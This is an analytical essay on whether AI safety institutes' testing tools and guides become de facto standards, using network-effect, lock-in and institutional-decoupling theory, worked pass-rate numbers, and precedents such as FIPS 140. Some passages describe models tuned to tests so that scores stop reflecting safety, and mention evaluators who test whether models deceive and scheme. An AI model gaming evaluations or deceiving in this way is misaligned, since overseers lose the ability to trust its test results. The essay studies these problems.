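# Do safety institutes' AI testing frameworks become de facto standards?

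## What safety institutes publish, and what a de facto standard is

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and develops methods for doing so. The first two, in the United Kingdom and the United States, date from November 2023. Institutes publish testing software, guidance on how to test, and reports on particular models. Almost none of this is binding, but a government department may ask for an institute's tests in a contract, a legislator may write them into a bill, and AI companies may adopt them because their competitors have. A voluntary document then starts to work like a rule. Whether this is welcome is a harder question than how far it has gone, because it depends on whether following an institute's methods shows that a system is safe or only that an organisation has completed a checklist.

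### The institutes and their powers

*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) traces the British institute to a Foundation Model Taskforce that the government announced in April 2023. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute that November, around the time of the AI summit at Bletchley Park, and was renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The abbreviation "UK AISI" covers both names. UK AISI describes itself as a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It had roughly 100 employees in May 2026, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), and by its own count has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models.

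The American body is part of NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and has had three names in three years. It was first called the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (NIST, 2025). In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, after President Trump's preferred term for AI. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). It works through voluntary agreements with developers and had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models, according to Edwards (2026) in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*. It has recently stopped publishing its evaluations.

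Since November 2024 these bodies have also worked through a network of ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. They called it the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025, when they dropped "safety" and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES, or simply the Network). The UK government's announcement of the change, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, also named the UK as coordinator.

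Most of the institutes have no power to compel anyone. Araujo and colleagues list "no regulatory powers" among the defining traits of the British, American and Japanese bodies. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the British institute's founding document, states that the institute is not a regulator, will not designate any system "safe", and takes no responsibility for decisions to release one. The EU AI Office is the exception, because it evaluates models and represents the EU in the Network, as an institute would, but also regulates.

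The lack of legal power matters most for access to models. Davies, Strait and Birtwistle's *Safety first?* (2024), a critique published by the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent British research body, cites press reports that three of the four major developers had not given UK AISI the pre-release access it had asked for. Access has since improved. Marta Granados Hernández, writing for the transatlantic policy think tank CEPA, reports that the institute has agreements with OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. She adds that before OpenAI released GPT-5, the institute found more than a dozen weaknesses that could have helped users develop biological weapons, and that OpenAI fixed them all. The institute could not have compelled OpenAI to do so, which shows that it can have influence without legal power, at least while companies want its help.

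### Four things that go by the name "framework"

People who say a company "follows the institute's framework" may mean any of four different products, and how an organisation adopts a product depends on which of the four it is.

The most literal kind of testing framework is **testing software**, which gives a model questions or tasks, records its responses and scores them. The best known is UK AISI's Inspect, which is free for anyone to use. Another is Moonshot, from Singapore. In June 2026 UK AISI added an Engineering Playbook that makes public more of the systems behind its own tests. Researchers can take single components from it, and organisations can use the whole as a blueprint for an evaluation platform. Adopting software is easy to do and easy for outsiders to observe, but it commits the adopter to very little. Inspect can run bad tests as well as good ones, and two companies that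 both use it may have asked their models entirely different questions.

**Guidance on test methods** requires more of those who adopt it. The main examples are NIST AI 800-2, a draft American guide to benchmark testing, and the Network's first joint guide, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The joint guide sets out steps for an outside evaluator, who first decides why the evaluation is happening, defines exactly what it should measure, and checks that the chosen test measures it. The evaluator picks among existing public tests by looking at their difficulty, their quality and the risk that the model saw the answers in training. The remaining steps are to settle the procedure, work to draw out the model's full ability (elicitation), run the test and look for bugs. An evaluator adopts the guide by following and documenting these steps, which a buyer could require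 in a contract.

The joint guide, which has ten names on it, covers only automated tests of models, mostly tests of what a model can do. NAAIMES leaves out attempts to break a model's safeguards, tests of how a model tends to behave, studies of whether it helps people do harm, and most of the special problems of testing AI agents, which act over many steps with tools. It also leaves out how to interpret results, so an evaluator could follow the whole guide correctly and still have no guidance on whether the score means that anyone should release or buy the model. These gaps are not a failing in a first document, and the members may cover them later, but for now they limit what "we followed the Network's best practice" could mean.

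In February 2026, the AI Security Institute reported that the Network's members agreed that evaluators should test systems but had not settled how. A system is the product built around a model (the trained network), together with its instructions, filters, tools and users.

An institute's **own tests of a particular model** are a third product. The AI Security Institute published several in 2026, including assessments of the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and a joint assessment with CAISI of the Chinese model Kimi K3. NIST published CAISI's evaluation of another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. Others can rely on these findings, though they can't adopt them as they would a tool. For example, a developer might cite a finding in its release documents, or a buyer might treat it as a reason to go ahead.

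Copying the method behind such a finding is harder. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from October 2024, describes three tiers of testing. The first is quick automated testing, which takes a week or two including the write-up. If a result is worrying or surprising, experts probe the model manually and people tailor the elicitation to it. The third tier, for large jumps in ability, can add trials of whether the model helps human users do something dangerous, and may take several weeks. The institute also keeps some details of its methods confidential so that developers cannot game them, according to All Tech Is Human's *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes*. Other evaluators can repeat whatever the institute has released as open software, but they have to trust the institute about the rest.

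The last category is **risk-management guides**. The most cited is NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, before the US institute existed. It describes how an organisation should put someone in charge of AI risks, identify those risks in its own setting, measure them and act on them, but it contains no model tests. It is meant as much for a hospital buying a chatbot as for the company that built it. An organisation adopts it by writing policies, assigning responsibilities and keeping records. Because the guide is so general, an organisation can easily claim to follow it, and outsiders will find that claim hard to refute.

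Evidence that one of these publications has been adopted does not show that the others have. For example, a law that names the Risk Management Framework does not show that anybody must use Inspect, and frequent downloads of Inspect do not show that evaluators follow the Network's guide.

### Standards, formal and de facto

A standard is a written specification that many parties use in common, whether for a product, a way of working or a test. It is a *formal* standard if a recognised standards body (ISO internationally, or CEN-CENELEC and ETSI in Europe) has adopted it. Publication by a government agency, such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is not enough. In May 2026, NIST reorganised its AI consortium, a group of outside organisations, and assigned one task group to write "zero drafts" on AI testing. These are early texts, as complete as the group can make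 them, intended for a standards process that the private sector runs and that may then produce a formal standard.

A *de facto* standard is a specification that most of a field follows, or expects others to follow, even though no law or standards body requires it.

*Conformity assessment* means checking that a product or organisation meets a specification, and either the maker or an outsider may do it. *Assurance* means confidence, justified by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

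ABC News contrasts AI with cars, which the US road safety agency tests by running them into walls with dummies inside. The agency publishes the data and sets national standards. The instructions for the crash (how fast, into what, with which dummy) are a test method. The limit on the force the dummy may suffer is part of the standard, which here is legally binding. Crashing the car and comparing the reading with the limit is conformity assessment. Assurance is a parent's good reason to think that their children would survive an accident on a real road. A car could meet the limit without providing that assurance if real accidents differ enough from the test crash.

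If no law or standards body required the crash test, but buyers and insurers refused to buy or insure a car that had not undergone it, the test would be a de facto standard.

AI safety institutes have mostly published test methods without pass marks. Conforming to such a method means running the test properly, whatever the result. In *Early lessons*, UK AISI said it had stopped at methods because the science was too young for independent evaluations to work as certification.

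Wide use is the most obvious sign that a testing framework has become a de facto standard, but on its own it is the weakest. Organisations may use a free, well-made tool because it saves them writing their own, without anyone expecting them to use it, and they will drop it when something better appears. Stronger evidence is that organisations with a real alternative use the framework, and that they run the same tests in the same way rather than just using the same program.

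Citation in contracts and laws is stronger evidence, because somebody with authority or money has written the framework down as the thing to follow. How strong it is depends on the wording: "consistent with recognised guidance, such as" leaves the choice of framework open, while "shall provide the results of" leaves very little choice. Preparing to use tests in government purchasing is also different from requiring them in a contract. CAISI's memorandum with the General Services Administration, the main US federal purchasing agency, is by itself only preparation, since its purpose, according to NIST, is to support evaluation when departments buy AI.

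The third sign is a penalty for departing from the framework. A company that uses other methods might lose a sale, pay more for insurance, face awkward questions from a regulator or have a weaker position in court. This sign best separates a standard from a popular product, because methods that evaluators can drop without penalty are influential but not a standard. It is also the hardest sign to observe, since firms seldom announce why they lost a contract.

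None of the three signs measures safety, so a framework could show all of them and still give a buyer little information about whether a model will do harm.

### Where people disagree

The hopeful view is that institутes' methods can be the basis for a common standard. Members of the Network say they want "internationally recognised approaches" to measuring advanced AI. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) argues that if expert institutes agree on how to measure, evaluations by different people become easier to compare. At present they are often hard to compare, because one evaluator's low score may reflect a safer model or just a worse prompt.

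Granados Hernández adds a political reason. If every government writes its own tests, companies face overlapping regimes, but governments do not want to depend on the companies' own claims or on classified American assessments. She thinks UK AISI is the best place "for now" to get an independent appraisal, because it hired strong technical staff early, has the companies' cooperation, publishes its methods through Inspect, and is respected in both Washington and Brussels. These are reasons to trust one institute's judgement in a crisis, and they support a common standard only if others can use its methods without the staff and access that made them work.

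Not all members want the same thing from a common approach, either. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) presents American participation as a way to promote practices that "reflect American values". The duties listed in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* include helping to ensure US dominance of international standards. Members can agree on how to log a test run despite that sort of rivalry, but they might not agree on which risks to test for or how much risk is too much.

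Herbie Bradley, who helped set up the British institute and is now founding an AI company, doubts that any single outside evaluator could set global standards. Granados Hernández, who reports his view, also gives a plausible reason for it, which is that different risks need different expertise. METR, a research institute in Berkeley, specialises in testing whether models can copy themselves and act on their own, and Apollo Research, in London, in testing whether they deceive and scheme. An institute with excellent expertise in biological weapons isn't necessarily qualified to set the test for deception. Bradley's doubt counts against the idea that the world will converge on the British institute's methods, though it doesn't rule out a shared method that ten governments write together and specialists complete.

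The Ada Lovelace Institute has argued that wide adoption could give false comfort. Its *Under the radar?* (2024) draws on interviews with 16 experts from AI developers, testing firms, universities and civil society. Thirteen said that an evaluation can indicate that a model is unsafe but cannot prove that it is safe. One reason is that a finite set of tests cannot cover every use of a general-purpose model. Developers also have an incentive to train on the test questions or choose the tests on which their models do well, and a published measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

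*Safety first?* adds two objections that better test questions would not fix. Small changes to a product can alter a model's behaviour, so a test of one version may be a poor guide to the version buyers get. Safety also depends on who uses the system and for what, which a laboratory test of the model alone leaves out. Davies, Strait and Birtwistle wanted UK AISI to work with regulators on tests for particular settings. They also wanted Parliament to give the institute and those regulators the power to block a release, as medicines regulators can.

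These criticisms date from 2024, and the complaint about access has lost some force since. The argument about what a test can prove has not weakened, and UK AISI accepts much of it, having refused from the start to call any system safe. The remaining dispute is about what happens when others use its methods, because a purchasing form that cites a benchmark won't include the disclaimer from the institute's founding document. Computing's *Experts uncover flaws in hundreds of AI safety and performance tests* describes benchmarks as already the industry's main form of quality assurance, in the absence of comprehensive regulation. If that is right, one argument for government tests is that buyers will rely on tests anyway, so governments may as well make good ones. The worry is that buyers will rely on a test more heavily if it has a government's name on it.

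## Theory: why voluntary tests spread, and why passing them may prove little

Safety institutes' tests are voluntary, so a test spreads only if adopters benefit from using it. The benefit depends partly on the test's quality and partly on who else uses it. A buyer can compare two suppliers' scores only if both ran the same test in roughly the same way, so each new user makes the test a little more useful to the others. Economists call this a *network effect* and worked out its consequences by studying telephones, computers and typewriters.

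### How use attracts use

The standard account is Katz and Shapiro's *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (1985), which describes three ways a product becomes more valuable as more people use it. A telephone is more useful when more people have one, a computer that sells well attracts more software, and a popular car is easier to repair because more garages know the model. A testing framework could gain in all three ways. Evaluators who share a method can compare results, a widely used program attracts people who write tests for it, and its users can hire staff who already know it. Katz and Shapiro also mention in a footnote that buyers may treat popularity as a sign of quality. This is the worrying effect for safety tests, because a test's popularity is no evidence that it catches dangerous models.

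In Katz and Shapiro's model, a consumer will pay up to r + v(y), where r is the product's value to that person apart from the network and v(y) is the extra value of belonging to a network of size y. The extra value rises with size, but ever more slowly. People choose before they know the network's size, so y is a forecast. Katz and Shapiro find that when rival products don't work together, there can be several outcomes in which the forecast comes true. If people expect one seller to dominate, they will pay more for its product, and it does dominate. With the same costs and tastes but different expectations, several sellers could have stayed in the market.

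A simplified version shows how this might work for a test method. The numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose that an evaluator adopts a shared method if

v + b·n > c

where v is now a fixed number, the method's value to the evaluator on its own. The benefit of everyone else using it is b, the share of evaluators already using it is n, and the cost of switching from in-house methods is c. Let v = 2, b = 10 and c = 6. The method isn't worth adopting on its merits, because 2 is less than 6. If 30% of evaluators use it, its value is 2 + 3 = 5, which is still too little. The threshold is n = 0.4. Now a government department says that it will buy only systems tested with this method, and use rises from 30% to 45%. The value becomes 6.5, and every remaining evaluator gains by switching, including those who will never work for a government supplier. The department moved 15% of the field and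 the rest followed.

If expectations matter as much as Katz and Shapiro think, a believable announcement from the department may be enough, even without a signed contract, if it makes evaluators forecast a share above 40%.

But real evaluators differ, and the result is sensitive to how much they differ. Suppose the method's own value is spread evenly from −8 for the evaluator it suits worst to 12 for the one it suits best, with the same average of 2. Then 30% adopt it even with no other users, their use draws in more, and the share climbs to 60% and stops. The other 40% don't adopt it because it suits their work badly. There is no tipping point, and a government push to 45% only speeds up the climb to 60%. This may be the better picture of a field in which one group tests for help with biological weapons and another for deception. Tipping seems most likely for the parts that nearly everyone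 needs in the same form, such as testing software and the format of results, and least likely for the tests themselves.

Not everyone gains equally from a common method. Katz and Shapiro find that firms with large networks or good reputations tend to oppose compatibility, even when it would benefit society, while small firms tend to favour it, sometimes even when it costs more than it is worth. By analogy, a leading AI company with a large private test suite has the least to gain from a shared one. In the model, compatible products form a single network, whoever made them. This suggests that evaluators who agreed only on how to record and report results could get much of the benefit of comparison without all using the same tool.

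Stephen Margolis and Stan Liebowitz think economists have overused the idea of network externalities. They argue that some supposed externalities are only price changes, which cause no overall loss, and that the people involved can settle many of the others through ownership and contracts. The objection has some force here because ten governments and a handful of large AI companies can meet and agree on a method, as the Network's members have begun to do, whereas millions of telephone buyers could not. With so few parties, accident and momentum are less likely to decide which method wins.

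### Getting stuck with an early choice

Once a method has spread, it can be hard to replace. The usual example is the QWERTY keyboard, whose history David (1985) tells in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*. Christopher Sholes built a typewriter whose type bars jammed when struck in quick succession, and he rearranged the keys to reduce the jams. Remington's mechanics nearly finished the layout in 1873. At the start of the 1880s the United States had perhaps 5,000 of these machines, and other inventors were already building typewriters that could not jam in that way. The industry still settled on QWERTY in the 1890s, because touch typing had arrived and typists had learned it on Remington's keyboard. Manufacturers could change their keys cheaply, but typists could not easily relearn theirs, so manufacturers adopted the layout typists already knew.

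David names three conditions for this kind of lock-in: the parts of a system must fit together, the cost per user must fall as more people join, and people must have made investments they cannot easily undo. *Path dependence* is the general name for outcomes that depend on early events. The encyclopedia entry *Path Dependence* finds the same conditions in railways, where new lines nearly always took the gauge of the lines they joined, even when engineers preferred another. AI testing plausibly meets all three. The software has to work with the tests, shared tools cost less per user to maintain as more people use them, and staff learn one way of working. Old results may be the hardest to give up, since an evaluator who changes method can no longer compare this year's model with last year's.

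*On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) showed that the order in which people adopt two competing technologies can decide which one wins. In its model, adopters arrive one at a time in random order. Half prefer technology A and half prefer B, but each technology also becomes more rewarding with every earlier adopter. If someone prefers A by 5 points and each earlier adopter adds half a point to a technology's value, that person will still choose B once B is more than ten adopters ahead (5 ÷ 0.5 = 10). Until one side has such a lead, the gap moves randomly, as in a series of coin tosses. After that, even people who prefer the losing technology choose the winning one, and the lead can only grow. The winner need not be the better technology, nobody could have predicted it from people's preferences, and a small subsidy will not reverse it. The published version,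 *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989), added that this tendency towards lock-in can get worse when adopters rationally anticipate one another's choices.

Lock-in is harmful only if a better alternative exists, people know about it, and switching to it would not cost much, according to FindLaw's reference entry on path dependence. David's evidence against QWERTY was typing records, a US Navy retraining experiment and Apple's advertising copy, which is rather weak support for the conclusion that an industry chose the wrong system. It will be harder still to show that evaluators have settled on the wrong safety test, because someone would first have to establish which test best predicts harm.

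Lock-in is more dangerous for safety tests than for keyboards because a test, unlike a keyboard, can get worse with use, as developers learn to prepare for it. Evaluators will therefore need to replace tests regularly, and Farrell and Saloner (1986), in *Installed Base and Compatibility*, explain how switching standards can go wrong. The first to switch suffer most from being incompatible with everyone else, so a field may wait too long, which they call "excess inertia". But those who stay behind are stranded once others have left, so a field may also move too fast. A safety institute that retires an old test and publishes its successor on the same day would reduce the risk of waiting too long, though it might increase the risk of moving too fast.

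### Pressure to look alike

Network effects explain why an organisation would want to use the same test as others, but not why it might want others to know that it does. Sociologists offer a different theory for that. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Unlocking the “Iron Cage” of Corporate Conformity*, it began with observations such as those of Walter Powell, then a young academic, who watched students in colourful clothes dash into the bathrooms before job interviews and come out in muted business dress. He and Paul DiMaggio wondered why organisations in the same field also come to resemble one another.

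DiMaggio and Powell (1983), in *The iron cage revisited*, gave three reasons why organisations in a field become alike. *Coercive* pressure comes from organisations that others depend on, such as a government that pays them, and from society's expectations. *Normative* pressure comes from professions, whose members learn the same idea of proper work and carry it from one employer to the next. *Mimetic* pressure leads managers who don't know what works to copy an organisation that seems to be doing well. DiMaggio and Powell note the paradox that each organisation may be changing for sensible reasons of its own while the field as a whole becomes more uniform.

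They also proposed conditions under which organisations should become more alike, and AI testing meets several of them. A supplier may depend on a few large customers for its income. The technology is uncertain, and goals are vague because "safe enough" has no agreed meaning. Evaluators form a small profession, and they can take their methods with them when they move between institutes, companies and independent testers. Meeting these conditions doesn't prove that pressure spreads a given framework. Organisations also resemble one another when they have all found the same good solution, and a count of adopters can't distinguish between these explanations.

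How adopters use the framework is more informative. An evaluator who wants comparable results has to use the same questions, settings and scoring as everyone else, whereas a company that wants to look responsible only needs to name the framework in its documents. If a framework spreads through coercion or imitation, many more organizations may cite it than follow it.

### Adopting a policy without doing the work

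Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, built a theory around this gap. They argued that organisations adopt many of their offices, policies and procedures because society regards them as proper, whether or not they help with the work. They called these "myths" because people take their usefulness for granted. An organisation that adopts a myth gains legitimacy, money and a better chance of survival, whether or not the myth is true. Meyer and Rowan note that using an accepted technique also "displays responsibility and avoids claims of negligence", which gives a company's lawyers good reason to favour a government framework even if its engineers haven't tried it yet.

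Real work seldom fits a general rule, so enforcing the rule strictly would disrupt the work, and checking compliance would reveal the mismatch publicly. Meyer and Rowan think that organisations avoid both by *decoupling*, which means keeping the formal policy while letting people do the job in their own way. Organisations also describe their goals in terms that anyone can meet. Meyer and Rowan give the example "Hospitals treat, not cure, patients". An AI company might report that it carried out evaluations but leave out what it would have done about a bad result. Inspections become ceremonial, and outsiders accept this, perhaps because a buyer who has approved a supplier seldom wants to reopen the question.

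The theory applies less to products that customers can judge, where Meyer and Rowan expect efficiency to decide who succeeds. Customers and governments can inspect and discredit a car much more easily than a high school graduate. A chatbot's buyer can tell within a day whether it writes good letters, but can hardly tell whether it would help a determined user make a pathogen. We should therefore expect more ceremony in safety testing than in tests of usefulness.

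Organisations can decouple policy from practice without committing fraud. Meyer and Rowan stress that people in such organisations often work hard behind the scenes to make things turn out well, and that their good faith may be the most sensible response to rules that don't fit. A ceremonial policy is therefore weak evidence of how safely a company works, since a company may ignore a perfect evaluation policy or have excellent safety engineers despite a poor one. *Faking it or muddling through* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012) studied 17 multinational companies through 359 interviews with insiders and outsiders, and found that firms under identical pressure decoupled in different ways and for different reasons. When firms left the response to local units without coordinating it across the company, the gap between policy and practice was sometimes deliberate and sometimes unplanned.

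Westphal and Zajac, in *Explaining institutional decoupling*, studied large American corporations that came under pressure in the late 1980s and early 1990s to show that their managers were under control. Many announced programmes to buy back their own shares. Some carried them out, while others left them largely symbolic. Researchers could tell the difference because outsiders can compare the number of shares a company buys with the number it promised to buy. They cannot check an AI company's promise to test "thoroughly" in this way unless the company publishes its logs or lets somebody in to read them.

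### Doing the work without reaching the goal

A company can also follow its policy fully without achieving the policy's purpose. Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, distinguish this *means–ends* decoupling from the older *policy–practice* kind, and argue that it has become more common and matters more. Outside demands for accountability push organisations to do what their policies promise, even when nobody can connect the work to a result. They expect such organisations to become more complex internally, reform themselves constantly and divert resources from their main purpose. In AI testing, policy–practice decoupling would mean that a company adopts a test but does not run it properly, while under means–ends decoupling it would run the test perfectly and get a score that has little to do with whether the system does harm.

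The accounting scholar Michael Power described a similar drift in *The Audit Society* (1997). Auditing had spread in Britain from company accounts to hospitals, universities and much else. Auditors could not easily judge teaching or medicine themselves, so they checked whether the organisation had a system for controlling quality, and organisations learned to produce the records these checks required. Power worried that audits reassure people whether or not the underlying work has improved. A buyer who asks only whether a supplier has an AI risk process is making much the same kind of check.

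*Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, by Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom (1991), explains why honest and competent people would let this happen. In their model, a worker has several tasks, and the employer can measure only some of them. The worker divides limited time so that an extra hour on any task would bring the same reward. If the employer pays more for a measured task, the worker spends more time on it and less on the unmeasured ones. A teacher whose pay depends on test scores will spend less time on curiosity and clear thinking, which the tests leave out. If the unmeasured work matters enough, the best contract may be a fixed wage with no bonus. The result depends on the tasks competing for time, and it can reverse when effort on one task makes another easier.

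In AI safety, the argument depends on that condition. If teaching a model to refuse the requests in a test also makes it refuse dangerous requests in general, then rewarding the test does no harm and may help. If it only teaches the model to recognise that sort of question, a contract that depends on the score gives the developer a reason to neglect everything else. The argument gives some support to the institutes' practice of publishing methods without pass marks, because developers put less effort into training for such tests, at least until a buyer adds a pass mark of its own.

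Charles Goodhart, then an economist at the Bank of England, observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down once the authorities rely on it for control. He was writing about monetary policy, but people now apply *Goodhart's law* to any measure that becomes a target. A good score on a safety test may go with safe behaviour among models whose developers have never seen the questions, because both come from the same careful training. Once developers optimise for the score, some models score well without that training, and the score no longer distinguishes them from carefully trained models. Even without cheating, a team weakens the link between score and safe behaviour if it tries ten versions of a model and releases the one with the best score.

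### What a pass is worth

How much this matters depends on how many unsafe systems a test catches. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 AI systems are unsafe for the use that buyers have in mind, and that a test catches 70% of the unsafe systems and passes 95% of the safe ones. These figures are again illustrative, and nobody knows the real ones. The test passes 30 unsafe systems and 855 safe ones, so the chance that a system is unsafe falls from 10% before the test to about 3.4% (30 in 885) if it passes. That is useful information, but a buyer who assumes that a system is safe because it passed will be wrong about one time in thirty.

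Now suppose that developers tune their systems to the test, which then catches only 20% of the unsafe ones. It passes 80 unsafe systems and the same 855 safe ones, so the chance that a passing system is unsafe rises to about 8.6%. If the test catches only 5% of unsafe systems, it fails safe and unsafe systems at the same rate. A pass is then no evidence of safety, because the chance that a passing system is unsafe is 10%, the same as before the test.

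| Share of unsafe systems caught | Systems that pass, out of 1,000 | Chance that a passing system is unsafe | Chance that a failing system is unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 885 | 3.4% | 61% |
| 20% | 935 | 8.6% | 31% |
| 5% | 950 | 10% | 10% |

The pass rate rises from 88.5% to 93.5% as the test gets worse. An outside observer might conclude that the industry had become safer, although 100 of the 1,000 systems are unsafe throughout. A rising pass rate is good news only if results improve by the same amount on a new test that developers haven't had time to prepare for.

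While the test still works, a buyer learns much more from a failure than from a pass, as most of the experts whom the Ada Lovelace Institute interviewed would expect. The risk that remains after a pass also depends on how common unsafe systems are to begin with. If half of all systems were unsafe instead of a tenth, a system that passed the good version of the test would still have a 24% chance of causing harm. The same certificate should therefore reassure a buyer less about a new and risky kind of product than about a familiar one, but certificates usually omit this.

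Having one standard also has a drawback. Suppose a buyer runs a second test that is equally good and makes its mistakes independently of the first. It catches 21 of the 30 unsafe systems that got through and passes 9, so the chance that a system with two passes is unsafe falls to about 1.1%. If the second test is a near copy of the first, the same 30 get through again and the buyer learns almost nothing. Network effects push evaluators towards one shared test, which makes results comparable but gives everyone the same blind spots. Evaluators could avoid some of this by sharing the software and reporting format while varying the questions, though their results would then be less comparable.

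### The case for checklists

Checklists are still useful, because people under time pressure forget things, even things they know well. If an evaluation has ten necessary steps, and a competent evaluator remembers each one 95% of the time, independently of the others, all ten get done in only about 60% of evaluations (0.95^10 ≈ 0.6). A list on the wall is free and closes most of that gap. The Network's joint guide contains steps of this sort. For example, checking whether a model saw the test questions in training is not difficult, but an evaluator who forgets to do it may publish a worthless score.

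A list also makes evaluations easier to compare, because it gets evaluators to record their settings. It makes omissions easier to notice too, so a buyer without technical staff can at least ask why the section on known limitations is empty.

*Means versus Ends in Opaque Institutional Fields* (Wijen, 2014) gives the fullest account of the benefits and limits of strict voluntary standards. It examines sustainability labels, such as those for timber and fish, in "opaque" fields, where outsiders have trouble observing what firms do, tracing its effects and measuring the results. Firms in these fields can easily adopt a label without doing the work it requires. Standard-setters respond with concrete, uniform rules, strong incentives and lists of best practice, and Wijen thinks they are right to, because these measures secure compliance. But rigid rules suit complicated and varied problems badly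 and leave firms little room to use their own judgement. Rules that reduce one kind of decoupling, where firms adopt a standard without following it, can therefore worsen another, where firms follow the standard without achieving its goals. Of the studies he cites on whether such labels work, some found a positive effect, others a modest one, and a few none or a negative one.

AI safety is probably more opaque than forestry, since nobody can count the catastrophes that a test prevented. Wijen thinks that designers of standards in such fields can still reduce the trade-off by writing the key rules with the whole system in mind, getting adopters to take on the goal as their own, and allowing narrower standards for particular settings. An AI testing guide could similarly fix the steps that are the same everywhere, such as keeping logs and reporting settings, and ask for a written argument where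 judgement is needed, for instance on why a test suits a particular use. The argument will be harder to audit than the log, and a buyer who can't afford someone able to assess it will tend to check only the fixed steps.

A checklist is therefore best at preventing known mistakes. It helps least with dangers its writers didn't foresee, and the models that institutes test keep acquiring abilities that no earlier model had. Its value also depends on what it replaces. A company that did no testing before will probably be safer with a list, but one that already has a strong team may end up worse off if the list takes up the team's time.

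### What the evidence should look like

These theories make different predictions, some of which can be tested against records. If network effects are spreading a framework, its users should run the same tests with the same settings and exchange results. Adoption should speed up after a large user joins, even among organisations with no tie to that user, and should continue after any requirement to use the framework ends. If coercion is spreading it, adoption should be concentrated among firms that depend on the government, follow the dates of rules and contracts, and fade when these lapse. If imitation is spreading it, the adopters should be the organisations least sure of what to do, and they should copy even the parts of a leader's practice that make no sense in their own case. If professional norms are spreading it, companies should adopt a method after hiring people who used it elsewhere.

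If there is policy–practice decoupling, comparing companies' documents with their logs would show that they cite a framework but cannot produce the test runs, or that they ran the tests after deciding to release the model. Evidence against decoupling would be that companies regularly disclose their test settings and have delayed releases because of test results.

Documents and logs can't reveal means–ends decoupling, because they will show that the rules were followed. *How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling* (2024) calls for research on corporate social responsibility to shift from whether companies carry out their programmes to how the programmes affect society and the environment. For AI tests, that means comparing scores with how models behave on new questions and in real use. If Goodhart's law applies, models should do better on published tests than on equally hard unpublished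 ones, and the gap should widen the longer a test has been public and the more money depends on it. If Wijen is right, stricter rules should bring more complete paperwork and a weaker link between paperwork and harm. The theory would be weakened if organisations that followed a framework closely had fewer serious incidents than similar organisations that did not, and if the difference persisted as the framework grew more popular.

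## History: how earlier government and quality standards spread

For decades, governments and standards bodies have issued specifications that most firms could ignore, and some spread widely anyway. Four precedents are documented well enough to compare with the theories: the US rules for security products (FIPS 140 and the Common Criteria), the NIST Cybersecurity Framework, Britain's Cyber Essentials certificate and the ISO 9000 quality standards. There is much better evidence on how many organisations adopted them than on what adoption achieved.

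### Security products and the trouble with patches

FIPS 140 is NIST's standard for cryptographic modules, the software or hardware that encrypts data. Federal agencies that need encryption have to use a module that NIST has validated. According to NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program*, data encrypted by an unvalidated module counts as unprotected plaintext. An unvalidated module therefore can't meet an agency's need for encryption, however good it is.

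An outside laboratory tests the module and reports to NIST. The laboratory must then pay a fee before NIST reviews the report, according to NIST's *Modules In Process List*. A module that passes goes on an active list for five years.

Private customers never had to follow FIPS 140, but many probably use validated modules without having asked for them. FedRAMP (2025), the programme that clears cloud services for federal use, notes that most commercial providers in its marketplace serve both government and private customers. Even a separate government version may share much of its software and hardware with the ordinary one. If building two products costs more, suppliers have a reason to build one to the strictest customer's rules.

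A purchasing rule also supported the *Common Criteria*, an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products. NIST and the National Security Agency partnered in 1997 to run evaluations in the United States. From July 2002, federal policy required evaluated products in national security systems, which hold classified information or serve intelligence work. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined the arrangement in *Information Assurance* (2006). A supplier chose one of ten accredited laboratories, negotiated the price with it, and wrote the security claims that the laboratory tested the product against. Products on the government's validated list had met their suppliers' claims, but the committee that set the policy warned that a listing did not by itself mean a product was secure.

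Suppliers, laboratories and agencies told GAO that the evaluations uncovered flaws, which suppliers could fix, and improved how suppliers developed later products. But nobody had measured how well the programme worked. LinuxSecurity's *GAO security accreditation program a tough sell* reported that agencies often found that the products they needed were missing from the list, or that laboratories had evaluated only older versions. In Route Fifty's *Under attack* (2007), Jonathan Shapiro, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins and one of the programme's biggest critics, said the programme was sound and its evaluations were no worse than any other inspection, but that they were not worth what they cost.

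Other agencies could choose evaluated products for their ordinary systems but didn't have to. GAO thought that extending the requirement to them might strain the programme further, since it was already losing the staff who validated the laboratories' results.

Both programmes certify a particular version of a product, so when a supplier patches a security hole, the patched version has no certificate. Getting one can take most of a year. sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry* for one Intel module shows that it spent at least 341 days on NIST's list, 250 of them waiting for review. This is only one module, but NIST had already reported a significant backlog in 2020. Until the new certificate arrives, an agency must choose between a certified version with a known hole and a patched version without a certificate.

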